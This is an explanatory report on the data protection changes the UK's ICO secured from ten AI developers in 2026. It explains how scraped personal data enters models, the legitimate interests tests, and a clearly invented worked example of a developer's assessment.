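# The data protection commitments the UK's ICO secured from ten AI developers in October 2026

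## What the ICO announced, and the law it applies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of the largest developers of foundation models had changed, or had committed to change, how they handle personal data. Foundation models are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can serve many purposes; they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Seven of the ten developers are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Cohere, from Canada, DeepSeek, from China, and Stability AI, headquartered in London.

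DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists three kinds of change: clearer information about the use of personal data, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights over it, and tougher assessment of safeguards. The ICO obtained them through supervision, a process of questions, document review and negotiation that involves no formal finding that a company broke the law. The ICO said the companies had "made, or committed to make" the changes, which covers both finished changes and promises, so the count of ten companies is a poor measure of how much had changed by October. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the ICO was monitoring whether the companies deliver.

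The ICO published two documents alongside its news release, and some press coverage has conflated them. *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development* reports on its work with the model developers and sets out its positions on how UK law applies to them. The *Agentic AI call for evidence* is a six-week consultation, open until 20 November 2026, about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with little human direction. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* distinguishes the two documents. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) instead refers to "a new report on data privacy in agentic AI", which could suggest that the ten companies had made promises about agents. Their commitments came from the ICO's work on foundation models, and the ICO was still gathering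 evidence on agents.

The regulator also currently goes by more than one name, because a board-run Information Commission is replacing the ICO. The cover of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, carries the name "Information Commission's Office", and some lawyers already write "IC".

In the October announcement, the ICO, which is responsible for applying data protection law, acknowledged that the way developers now train these models makes it technically difficult to meet the law's requirements, according to a passage quoted by Privacy Laws & Business. It has taken the matter to the government. The difficulty comes from how developers collect their data and what training does with it.

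### How personal data gets into a model

Suppose a woman in Leeds posted on a public forum for people with epilepsy in 2011. She signed the post with her first name, named the primary school where she worked, described a change of medication and said her brother also had epilepsy. She has long forgotten the post and has never used a chatbot.

Her post can reach a developer through web scraping, in which a program automatically visits web pages, follows their links and saves the text. The developer may run the program itself or use a collection that somebody else has scraped. Either way, the forum page is one of an enormous number collected, and probably no employee ever reads it.

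Developers also collect data in ways other than scraping, and SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024), from a society for technology lawyers, notes that the ICO heard about some of them in its 2024 consultation. A forum's owner might license its archive, including the woman's post, to a developer for a fee, under a contract to which she is not a party. Some developers also train on people's conversations with their chatbots, often depending on the user's account settings. Those conversations can also be about other people. If a colleague asks a chatbot how to support a teacher who has seizures, and gives her name, the developer then holds information about her that she never put online.

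Developers then usually clean the text, removing duplicates and junk and sometimes filtering out certain kinds of personal information. In pre-training, software splits the remaining text into short fragments, and the model computes, for each position, how probable every possible next fragment is. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. The resulting file of numbers works without the original text, although a model can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

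The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers to typical questions. The ICO noted in its December 2024 account of the technology that this material can also contain personal data. The developer then deploys the model in its own products or sells access to other businesses, which may fine-tune it again on their own customers' records. Each prompt a user types may add more personal data, some of which may go back to the developer to train the next model.

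A person who has never used the technology can still have something at stake. A company has copied an account of her health and used it for a purpose she could hardly have foreseen in 2011. A chatbot will probably never reproduce a single post among billions word for word, but leakage in general is a real risk. According to Poireault, the ICO is concerned that reports increasingly show people extracting training data from models, and that material from the internet may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that let one program log in to another). The ICO wrote in 2024 that the processing is often invisible and runs across a complex supply chain, with particular risks for people who do not know it is happening.

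None of the legal duties waits for a leak, however. They begin when the developer collects the page.

### The legal terms

The most relevant statutes are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) deals with together. The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Parliament has since amended it, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

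*Personal data* is information relating to a living person whom somebody has identified or could identify from it. The woman's first name, city and school would identify her to anyone who knew her, even without her full name, and a username can also be an identifier. Information she posted publicly is still personal data. The sentence about her brother is his personal data, even though he didn't post it.

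The law regulates the *processing* of such data, which covers almost anything done with it, including collecting, storing, using and deleting it. Responsibility falls mainly on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed. The forum's owner is the controller for running the forum. A developer that collects the same page to train a model does so for its own purpose, so it is also a controller, with duties to a woman it has never dealt with. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company has trained a model, another has adapted it and a third has offered it to customers.

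A controller needs a *lawful basis*, which is one of the grounds in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. The best-known ground is consent, but nobody asked the woman for hers. Another is performance of a contract, but she has no contract with the developer. For scraped data, the argument therefore tends to settle on *legitimate interests*. ITPro's *Generative AI training in the crosshairs*, written when the ICO was first consulting on the question, sets out the three-part test for this ground: the purpose must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the individual's interests must not override it. A controller records how it worked through the test in a written legitimate interests assessment (LIA). At the time of that consultation, the ICO's provisional view was that a developer could rely on legitimate interests for scraped training data if it passed the test.

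*Special category data* covers health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexuality and a few similar matters. A controller that processes it must both have a lawful basis and meet one of the conditions in Article 9. The medication change in the forum post is health data, and a developer that scrapes widely will collect a lot of similar data without seeking it.

Controllers also have a *duty to inform*. They must identify themselves and tell people why they are using their data, on what lawful basis, and what rights those people have. Article 13 applies when a controller gets data directly from the person, as when somebody signs up for a chatbot, and Article 14 applies when the data comes from elsewhere. Article 14 is awkward for developers who scrape data, because they have no email address for the woman in Leeds and may not know that her data is in the collection. Developers were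 doing badly on this duty before the supervision programme began. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), writing as an executive director of the ICO, said that the ICO's consultation had found "a serious lack of transparency, especially in relation to training data".

*Individual rights* are what people can ask of a controller. Under Article 15, anyone may ask for a copy of their personal data, which the ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) calls a fundamental right. People can also ask a controller to correct or erase their data, and can object to its use, though most of these rights have conditions and exceptions. They depend heavily on the duty to inform, because people cannot object to processing they have never heard of. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's digest of the ICO's December 2024 positions,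 records the regulator's worry that developers were often ignoring requests.

*Data protection by design and by default* is the obligation in Article 25 to build compliance into a system from the start and to process, by default, only the data needed for the purpose. This is fairly easy to picture with an ordinary database, where the designers make sure that staff can find, correct and delete a person's record. A trained model has no such record for the woman in Leeds, so a developer that did not plan for her request before training may have few good ways of meeting it afterwards. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the ICO complained in 2024 that developers too often built systems in which a controller could not respond to access requests. This is probably the clearest case of the tension that the regulator conceded in October.

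The ICO's demands in 2026 follow from these duties. Poireault lists four: a developer that trains on personal data must identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to use their rights, and show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. To meet the last demand, a developer needs evidence that its safeguards work, not just a statement that it has them.

### Developers based abroad

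Most of the ten have their headquarters outside the UK, and much of the training may also take place abroad. Article 3 of the UK GDPR sets out when the law still applies. If a company has an establishment in the UK, such as an office, the law covers processing in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing happens. If it has none, the law still covers processing that relates to offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the UK, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

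DIGIT describes the ten as developers "operating in the UK", and Article 3 will usually give the same result for a company that runs a chatbot for British users. There is some room for argument, because Article 3 applies to particular processing and not to a company as a whole. A developer with no British office could say that it scraped data and trained its model before it offered anything to anyone in the UK. That argument looks weak once the company offers the resulting model to people in Britain.

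### The five questions in the ICO's report

*Mind the gap*, a comparison of the British and EU positions by Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, identifies five topics in the ICO's expectations for developers. The ICO's 2024 consultation, also on generative AI, covered five topics too: the lawful basis for scraping, individual rights, accuracy, the allocation of responsibility between controllers, and purpose limitation (the rule against collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one). Only lawful basis and individual rights appear as headings in both.

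Applied to the forum post, the five questions of 2026 run as follows:

- **Transparency:** what must a developer publish so that someone who is not its customer can find out that it trains on posts like hers?
- **Lawful basis:** can the developer show that it needed data of this kind, and that her interests do not outweigh its own?
- **Individual rights:** what can she obtain from the developer if she asks for a copy of her data, asks for its erasure or objects?
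- **Models and personal data:** does the finished model itself contain personal data, so that duties continue to attach to it even after the developer has deleted the training set?
- **Special category data:** which Article 9 condition, if any, allows the developer to use what she wrote about her epilepsy?

Jameson considers the question about special category data perhaps the most interesting of the five, and titles the discussion of it "a known problem without a solution". No condition in Article 9 of the EU GDPR, the source of the UK version, fits model development neatly or in general. Yet developers often rely on broad data collection, which makes them likely to process such data anyway.

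## How the ICO chose and supervised the developers

The ICO began questioning AI developers about personal data in April 2023, three and a half years before the October announcement. It published eight questions for anyone developing or using generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and the Italian regulator had ordered a temporary stop to it in Italy days before.

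The questions were familiar ones in data protection law. They covered the developer's lawful basis for processing personal data, whether it was a controller or processed data on someone else's instructions, and whether it had assessed the risks in writing. They also covered how it would tell people what it was doing, keep the data secure, avoid processing more than it needed, and respond when people exercised their rights. The last question was whether the system would make decisions about people with no human involved.

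Developers could not tell from the list which answers the ICO would accept. On lawful basis, for example, they needed to know whether the ICO would ever consider scraping on such a scale necessary, and nobody could say in 2023.

### The 2024 consultation

The ICO tried to fill that gap with a public consultation. Compliance Week reported its launch on 15 January 2024, with the first part open until 1 March. Four more parts followed that year, the last closing in September. In each part, the ICO set out its initial analysis of a topic and its proposed position, and asked for comments. The ICO said the purpose was to resolve uncertainty about how specific parts of UK data protection law apply to building and using these systems.

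The ICO received more than 200 responses, according to Almond's blog post for the ICO, and published its conclusions in December 2024. It had refined its position on two of the five topics: the lawful basis for scraped data and the engineering of individual rights into models. *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, found no drastic change of direction but saw signs that the ICO had taken feedback on board. It also highlighted the ICO's expectation that organisations demonstrate how their transparency measures work. That expectation is important for what came later because it meant the ICO could ask a company for such a demonstration.

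The consultation was a limited way to find out what developers were doing. Respondents chose what to tell the ICO, which replied with general positions for the whole industry and made no finding about any named company. The ICO would have to ask a particular developer to learn how that developer had weighed its own interests against those of the woman in Leeds.

### Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft

The ICO was already dealing directly with a few companies while the consultation ran. Three cases from 2024 show how the ICO worked before it had a dedicated programme.

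Meta's case is the clearest. The company planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the UK. The ICO passed on users' concerns and asked Meta to pause, while the Irish regulator pressed it over the same plans in the EU. Meta paused in June 2024. That September it announced that it would go ahead in the UK, after making it simpler to object and giving people longer to do so. The ICO responded that it had not approved the processing and would monitor it, and that Meta was responsible for ensuring and demonstrating compliance.

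LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had begun training generative models on its members' data by default, with a setting to opt out. After the ICO raised concerns, LinkedIn suspended this training for UK members in September 2024. It resumed in November 2025, again using the data of everyone who had not opted out. The pause lasted more than thirteen months, much longer than Meta's, but the outcome was similar.

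Microsoft's case was probably about Recall rather than training. Recall is a Windows feature that saves frequent snapshots of a user's screen so the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and the ICO made enquiries within days. In June the company switched the feature off by default, strengthened its encryption and sign-in checks, and then postponed the release.

The ICO claims credit for changes at all three companies in *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, a web page from January 2026. It says its work has improved transparency and security, and has stopped data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations. It adds that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and that "these users will benefit". That figure is almost useless as a measure of the three interventions' effect, because it includes people who have never used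 the companies' products and leaves out people who do not use AI but whose data a company processes.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the ICO caused. The Irish regulator was pressing Meta at the same time, and security researchers had publicly criticised Recall before Microsoft altered it. The ICO's influence is clearest at LinkedIn, which told the ICO that it had suspended the training.

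The training cases at Meta and LinkedIn were easier for the ICO because each company was using its own members' data. Each had a distinct activity it could stop, and could reach the people affected through a notification or an email. The foundation model programme had to deal with models that companies had already trained, often on data about people who had no account with them. Meta could offer Facebook users a better objection form, but people without an account would first have to find out that their data had been used.

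### The 2025 strategy and the "two years" of scrutiny

In June 2025 the ICO published a strategy on AI and biometrics, the technology of recognising people from physical features such as their faces. The strategy covered police use of facial recognition, automated decisions in recruitment, and foundation models. For foundation models, the ICO promised to secure assurances from developers about their use of personal data in training. This was a modest aim, because a company can give an assurance without changing what it does. The changes and promises of change that the ICO reported sixteen months later go somewhat further.

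Stan reports that the ICO set up its dedicated programme for supervising foundation model developers in 2025. She also writes that it secured the changes "after two years of scrutiny", which does not quite match that date. On 8 October 2026 the programme was at most 21 months old, and only about 16 months old if it began with the June strategy.

Two years before the announcement was October 2024, shortly after LinkedIn suspended its training and just before the ICO published the results of its consultation. The "two years" most likely include this earlier work, when the ICO was already pressing some developers and settling the positions it would later apply to all of them. If so, the ICO may not have been examining each company for the full two years. Meta had been answering its questions since mid-2024, but Cohere, which was not among the companies in the 2024 cases, may have been supervised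 for much less time.

In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary wrote jointly to the Information Commissioner to ask for a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation" by the end of May. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, describing its progress on the 2025 strategy and its plans for the following year, which included a code of practice on AI and guidance on agents. The programme already existed when the ministers wrote, so their letter does not explain why the ICO chose to supervise developers. It may have affected how hard the ICO pushed, but ministers had evidently been making similar requests for some time, since they asked the regulator to build on growth commitments it had already given them.

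### The eleven companies

The ICO chose eleven companies for the programme. Stan gives three criteria: the risk that a company was breaking the rules, its share of the UK market, and its use of higher-risk training data. She does not report how the ICO defined or weighted them, so the account below of how it applied them is partly inferred from the names.

Market share is the most conventional of the three and easily explains the choice of Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. It is also the least connected to scraping, since a developer's training data may include people who have never used its products. If the ICO had selected on market share alone, it would have done more for chatbot users than for the other people whose data trained the models.

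The other two criteria help to correct for this and probably explain some of the less obvious names. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and is little known to the British public. Stability AI is known for its image generators, and scraped image collections are likely to contain many photographs of identifiable people. DeepSeek had alarmed several regulators by early 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular and the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But Mistral, the best-known French developer, was not among the eleven. Without the ICO's weighting of the criteria, it is hard to say whether Mistral's market share was too small or it seemed less of a risk.

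Choosing companies by their risk of breaking the rules was also somewhat circular, because the ICO had to estimate that risk before it had examined their internal documents. It presumably relied on complaints, published privacy notices, responses to the consultation and what it had learned in 2024. A developer that published very little might have looked risky for that reason, or might have been overlooked because the ICO had little information about it.

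The ICO picked the companies for their size and risk, so their record is a poor basis for conclusions about smaller developers, which may have fewer lawyers and less to fear from bad publicity.

The eleventh company was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot, and the investigation was still under way in October. Stan does not give the reason for the pause. One sensible reason would be that supervision depends on a company being fairly open about its weaknesses, and a company under investigation has reason to be careful about what it volunteers. Poireault says the investigation concerns personal data in relation to Grok and the system's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video. If the ICO keeps to that focus while supervision is paused, broader questions about what xAI trains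 on, which its competitors have had to answer, may have to wait.

All ten companies that stayed in the programme are on the ICO's list of those that made or promised changes, so the list does not distinguish a developer that had a lot to fix from one that only reworded a privacy notice.

### What supervision involves

Privacy Laws & Business reports that the ICO described its method as monitoring developers and engaging with them to scrutinise their approaches to compliance and drive improvements. Press accounts give little more detail than this about the procedure and say much more about the results, but part of the procedure can be reconstructed from those results and from the 2024 cases.

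The ICO must have started by gathering information. It could read developers' public privacy notices without asking, but it needed the companies to hand over internal records. One of the commitments suggests that it saw some of these records, or at least asked about them. Apple has said that it will update its legitimate interests assessment to add details about its purposes and safeguards. Companies do not normally publish these assessments, so the ICO probably learned what Apple's contained before securing the promise, though Apple could have described the contents without supplying the text.

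Neither Privacy Laws & Business nor DIGIT reports what else the ICO requested, including whether it asked for samples of training data, lists of scraped websites, the results of tests for memorisation, or figures on how many people had asked for erasure and what happened to their requests. A regulator needs to see test results or run its own test to know whether a filter removes health information from forum posts, because a company's description shows only what the filter is meant to do. Neither publication says whether the companies answered voluntarily or the ICO used its legal powers to demand information.

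The ICO then had to compare what it received with what it thought the law required. By 2025 it could use the positions from its consultation as a common standard for companies with very different products. It is harder to judge how strictly it applied that standard. Poireault quotes the ICO's promise that its approach "will remain pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", which leaves it considerable discretion.

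The ICO then told companies what was wrong. In Meta's case the public could follow this fairly well, because the ICO announced that it had asked for a pause and later commented on what Meta had changed. The coverage of the 2025 programme, by contrast, does not record whether the ICO wrote formal letters or raised its concerns in meetings, whether it set deadlines, or whether it asked any of the ten to stop training while they made improvements. DIGIT and Privacy Laws & Business mention no such pause.

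A concern became a commitment when the company told the ICO what it had changed or would change. This step is probably the most important for judging the programme, and it is also the least clear. Suppose the ICO asked a developer for a way to remove a person's data from a trained model, and the developer offered a clearer web form for requests. The form would appear in October as an improvement, and outsiders would not know that the ICO had asked for more. A developer may also have offered a change that it was already planning. Telling these cases apart would require seeing the original concern alongside the commitment, but the press reports give only the commitments. They also do not establish whether the companies put their promises in a signed document or what happens if a company changes its mind.

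After that the ICO monitors progress. It has said it will keep working with developers that "engage constructively" and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. It took a similar position with Meta in September 2024, when it let the company proceed without giving it approval and continued to monitor it.

The Information Commission now monitors the ten sets of commitments that the ICO negotiated. It formally took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, eight days before the announcement, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the government department responsible. It keeps the ICO's existing powers.

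## Justifying the use of personal data for training

Developers write legitimate interests assessments (LIAs) because the UK GDPR's other lawful bases are poorly suited to scraped data. Apple has promised to update its LIA.

The ICO considered those other bases in its December 2024 response to the consultation. Neither consent nor contract works, because developers have no relationship with the people whose pages they scrape. People must also be able to withdraw consent, and removing their data could mean retraining the model at great expense. Legal obligation does not apply because no law requires a company to scrape the web. The "vital interests" basis is meant for protecting someone's life, which training a model does not do. Public task covers activities that the law sets out or that form part of a body's official role. Some respondents proposed it for the public sector, but the ICO thought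 it highly unlikely to apply even there.

These objections apply only to scraping. A company that trains on its own users' chatbot conversations could ask those users for consent, but that would not cover other people they mention, such as a teacher whose colleague typed in her name.

Many developers told the ICO that they never meant to process personal data and that any they collected was incidental. The ICO replied that the law applies whether or not the processing is intentional. It also found that many organisations focus on "personally identifiable information", which is a narrower category than personal data. A filter for personally identifiable information might delete phone numbers and email addresses but leave the forum post intact, including the first name, the school and the account of two people's epilepsy.

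### Whether the new lawful basis helps

Since 5 February 2026 the UK GDPR has had a seventh lawful basis, "recognised legitimate interest", which is easily confused with "legitimate interests". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added it as Article 6(1)(ea), according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). It is attractive because it has no balancing test. Parliament has already decided that certain purposes are important enough, so a controller only has to show that the processing is necessary for one of them.

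The short list of purposes covers national security and defence, emergencies, crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and disclosures to bodies that need the data for a public task. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) describes the basis as "much more limited in scope" than ordinary legitimate interests. A company that trains a small model to detect fraud might be able to use the crime purpose, but only for data the model needs for that job. It could hardly use that purpose to justify scraping an epilepsy forum for a general chatbot.

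Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulation, so this could change. The Act also gives examples of ordinary legitimate interests, including direct marketing and network security, but these still require the balancing test, and AI training is not among them. For now, developers who scrape still rely on the original basis, with its three tests of purpose, necessity and balance.

### The purpose test

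In an example with invented figures, a fictional developer called Larkmoor has scraped 1 billion web pages and wants to train a language model on them. It checks a random sample of 10,000 pages and finds personal data on 1,200, which suggests that about 120 million pages in the collection contain some. The post from Leeds is on one of them.

In a weak LIA, Larkmoor gives its purpose as "developing innovative AI that benefits society". The ICO does not forbid generic interests like this, but it warned in 2024 that they are less likely to pass the balancing test or to override a person's objection. Such a vague purpose also makes the necessity test too easy to pass, because almost any text helps to develop AI in some way and nobody could show that a particular page was unnecessary. The benefit is too vague to weigh, and the ICO expects developers to provide evidence of likely benefits rather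 than assume that an innovative model is beneficial.

Developers reasonably complained to the ICO that the later uses of a generative model are too open-ended to specify when they train it. Nobody could have listed everything people would do with ChatGPT before its release, for example. But a developer usually knows which products it plans to sell first and which abilities it will test, and it can revise its legitimate interests assessment (LIA) when those plans change. The law firm Cripps proposed changing the guidance so that developers would not need to identify a specific benefit. The ICO kept its position that even a developer of a model with many possible uses should set out a specific and clear interest.

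In a stronger LIA, Larkmoor writes that it wants to build a model that helps British retailers answer customers' written questions. It cites a trial in which twelve retailers cut their average reply time from nine hours to two. It explains why it collects each type of page: help pages for product vocabulary, forums for the way people describe problems, and news sites for general knowledge. It also lists uses the model is not meant for, such as answering questions about private individuals. Larkmoor covers the retail product in a separate entry, because the ICO treats developing a model and developing an application based on it as different purposes.

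With that record, somebody outside the company could ask whether a given type of page serves the stated use.

### The necessity test

A developer fails the ICO's necessity test if it could reasonably achieve its purpose without the high-risk, invisible processing that scraping involves. The processing does not have to be indispensable to pass.

The ICO has become stricter about whether developers need to scrape personal data. In January 2024 it initially thought that most generative AI training probably needed the volume and kind of data that scraping provides. By December it no longer regarded the question as settled, and it expected developers to show why other ways of collecting data were unsuitable. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, submissions about alternatives such as licensing seem to have particularly influenced the change. Many of these submissions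 came from the creative industries. Of the 77 organisations that responded on this topic, 18 were from the creative industries and eight were from the technology sector. Both groups had a financial interest, since developers would have to buy licences from the creative industries.

Licensing does not automatically protect people either. If the forum's owner sells its archive without telling anyone, the woman in Leeds is no better off than if the developer had scraped it. The ICO's example was limited to publishers that collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently.

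Developers answered that they cannot train these models without scraped data because they need so much text, and that varied text helps to avoid bias and inaccuracy. In its weak legitimate interests assessment (LIA), Larkmoor repeats this argument: "Language models need very large amounts of data, which only the web can supply." This may well be true, but it does not show that Larkmoor needs these billion pages. In a strong LIA, Larkmoor would compare the alternatives by training three small models on different sets of pages and giving each the same test of customers' questions.

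| Invented training set | Pages | Pages with personal data (estimated) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed and public-domain text | 150 million | 3 million | 71% |
| Filtered scrape, without most forums, personal profiles and directories | 600 million | 30 million | 83% |
| Full scrape | 1 billion | 120 million | 84% |

Training on the full scrape gains one percentage point over training on the filtered one, but it brings in 90 million more pages containing personal data. Larkmoor would struggle to show that this meets the necessity test, so it drops 400 million pages from its training data.

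The choice between the licensed set and the filtered scrape is harder. A twelve-point gap could be the difference between a useful product and a useless one, but Larkmoor has to explain why it could not close the gap by licensing more text. It can cite cost, because the test is what the company could reasonably do, but it should produce the publishers' quotes. It should also record whether it tried removing names and usernames from the pages it kept. Because results from small models do not always predict how a large one will behave, Larkmoor should say when it will repeat the comparison.

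### The balancing test

Larkmoor must now weigh its interest against the interests of the people on the remaining 30 million pages. It starts at a disadvantage because the ICO counts scraping for generative AI as high-risk, on the grounds that it combines innovative technology with processing that people cannot see. Larkmoor must therefore also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a separate written study of the risks, which its LIA can draw on.

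Much depends on what people could reasonably expect companies to do with their data. In 2024, the ICO said that a practice does not meet people's reasonable expectations just because it is common, especially when a company uses data invisibly or years after somebody provided it for another purpose. The ICO was rejecting a version of an argument Larkmoor might make, that everyone knows by now that AI companies scrape the web. The woman in Leeds was writing for other people with epilepsy, whereas a spokesperson who puts her name on a press release wants strangers to read and reuse it, so the spokesperson's expectations would count for much less against Larkmoor.

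Some respondents compared model training to web search, which also copies pages on a huge scale and which courts have already considered. The ICO was not persuaded that those rulings apply to model training. A search engine indexes pages and can remove a person's results on request, whereas a generative model combines information from its training data into new output, and developers' current practices make removal difficult.

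Apart from the risk of leaks, people can lose control over what they wrote, and they can lose money. The ICO gave the example of a fashion model losing work because a generative model has produced a digital version of her. Developers in the consultation argued that generative AI's benefits to society should weigh heavily against such harms. Those benefits can count if the developer has evidence for them, so Larkmoor's trial with retailers is useful again at this stage.

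Larkmoor's weak answer is that "the data is already public, the effect on individuals is minimal and we have robust safeguards". The law still protects public data, and Larkmoor's answer gives no evidence for the other two claims. The ICO found the same problem with safeguards across the industry in 2024. Respondents suggested many technical measures, but apart from theoretical ideas and proofs of concept, they supplied too little verifiable evidence for the ICO to judge how well the measures work.

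To give a strong answer, Larkmoor measures how well its safeguards work. It trains one version of the model on the full scrape without protections. It trains another on the filtered set after removing duplicate passages, because models tend to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. For each version, testers randomly pick 10,000 pages containing personal data, give the model the start of a passage and count how often it completes the personal details correctly. The unprotected model does so for 40 pages and the protected one for three. Scaled up to each full training set, that is about 480,000 pages for the unprotected model and 9,000 for the protected one.

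This is a large reduction, but the model could still reproduce thousands of pages. The estimate is also rough because the sample had only three successes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,000 to 26,000, and someone with a cleverer method than Larkmoor's testers might extract more. A good record includes this remaining risk alongside the improvement, as well as a description of the people affected and what they could have expected, the name of the person responsible for each safeguard, and a date for the next test.

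As a further safeguard, Larkmoor publishes a list of the sites it has scraped and waits three months before training, so that anyone can ask to be left out without giving a reason.

On these facts, Larkmoor has a reasonable but not certain case, and small changes to the facts would alter the outcome. If the licensed set had scored 82%, Larkmoor would probably have failed the necessity test and never reached the balancing test. If most of the remaining personal data came from press releases and staff directories, its case would be stronger. If the product were a tool for looking people up by name, personal data would be central to its purpose and the possible harm would be far greater.

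Releasing the model for anyone to download would also count heavily against Larkmoor, because it could not recall the copies or add a filter to them later. Some respondents argued that licence terms deal with this risk. The ICO accepts such terms as a safeguard only if the developer can show that the terms contain data protection requirements and that the model's users meet them.

Larkmoor's filter would probably catch the post from Leeds if it classified the site as a health forum, but it might miss a similar post on a gardening forum. To use health data like this, Larkmoor would have to meet an Article 9 condition as well as pass all three tests.

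### What the ICO found in 2026

Coverage of the ICO's October report describes the shortcomings in developers' legitimate interests assessments (LIAs) mostly through what companies agreed to fix. Privacy Laws & Business mentions only Apple's LIA. Apple has promised to describe its purposes and safeguards, including its exclusion filters, so these were presumably missing or covered too thinly. That would leave gaps in both the purpose test and the balancing test. Anthropic's update to its privacy policy for non-users separates the purposes that apply at different stages of a model's development, but that policy is a public notice, so it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's LIA.

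Two companies are too few to show how common these gaps were. It is more surprising that neither Privacy Laws & Business nor the news reports mention necessity, because the ICO had toughened its position on it in December 2024. None of these sources describes a company promising to show why licensed data would not be enough. The developers may have satisfied the ICO on this point, or the ICO may equally have decided to press them on things they could change without collecting their data again.

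The clearest new expectation is that developers show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Neither Poireault nor DIGIT gives a threshold for "materially", and a single number would hardly suit such different models. On a sensible reading, a developer should name the risk, measure it with and without the safeguard, and show a difference large enough to matter to the people concerned. A filter that removes 5% of the phone numbers in a training set might reduce the risk slightly, but it would not meet that standard.

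The lawful basis has not changed since December 2024, when the ICO called legitimate interests the sole available basis for training on scraped personal data under current practices. EM Law (2026) still described the regulator's position that way in May 2026, and Apple would not need a legitimate interests assessment (LIA) unless it relied on legitimate interests for at least some of its data. However, the ICO has changed the proof it asks for. In 2024 it asked developers for much better transparency as a first step and said they might struggle to pass the balancing test. In 2026 it expects each developer to produce evidence about its own safeguards.

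One could read this demand, together with the ICO's admission that compliance is technically difficult, as a trade in which the ICO tolerates imperfect compliance for now in return for measured reductions in risk. The ICO has not described its approach this way. Such a position would be pragmatic but legally awkward, because the UK GDPR contains no lawful basis for processing that only nearly passes the balancing test.

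Privacy Laws & Business also quotes the ICO as expecting privacy-enhancing technologies to "continue to mature". An LIA can therefore go out of date. A filtering method that did not exist when Larkmoor chose its data might be a reasonable alternative a year later, and Larkmoor's original answer on necessity would then no longer be valid.

### How the European position compares

Osborne Clarke points out that developers that also serve people in the EU have a second set of expectations to meet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can justify training and used the same three tests.

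The EDPB requires the purpose to be an interest that is lawful, precisely stated, and real and present, not speculative. Its examples include a conversational agent that assists users and a system that detects fraud. These are about as specific as Larkmoor's retail model, and much more specific than "developing AI". To assess necessity, the EDPB asks regulators to consider how much personal data the developer uses and whether it could pursue the same interest less intrusively. If the developer could pursue that interest without personal data, the processing is not necessary. This is close to the ICO's position, although the ICO put more emphasis on licensing.

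The most useful difference is that the EDPB does not count measures the law already requires as mitigation in the balancing test, so a developer has to do something extra to improve its position. Larkmoor would get no credit for publishing a privacy notice it was already required to provide. It could claim credit for letting people opt out before training without giving a reason, because that goes beyond the ordinary right to object, which is conditional. The ICO did not make this distinction clearly in its 2024 response. It treated better transparency as a first step towards passing the balancing test, even though it thought many developers were failing in their basic duty to inform people. The EDPB's rule seems better, because otherwise a developer that had been breaking the law could improve its position just by starting to comply.

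Jameson finds that British and EU expectations broadly align but differ in practical detail and in the documentation they require. A developer could probably keep one legitimate interests assessment for both if it marked which safeguards go beyond its legal duties.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered this kind of argument in May 2025, when it refused, in interim proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and had no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. It also took into account that users could object or make their posts private. Those users had accounts and notice of Meta's plans, which people whose data is scraped from web pages usually lack, so the ruling supports a company like Larkmoor less strongly than it supports Meta.

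### Who checks the developer's answer

A sceptic could object that a balancing test written by the developer decides very little. The company weighs its own benefit against harm to strangers, with no common unit for comparing them, and keeps the result private. It may already have scraped the pages and paid for the computing power by the time its lawyers draft the legitimate interests assessment (LIA), and they seem unlikely to conclude that the project should stop. The UK GDPR does not mention LIAs by name or require companies to publish them.

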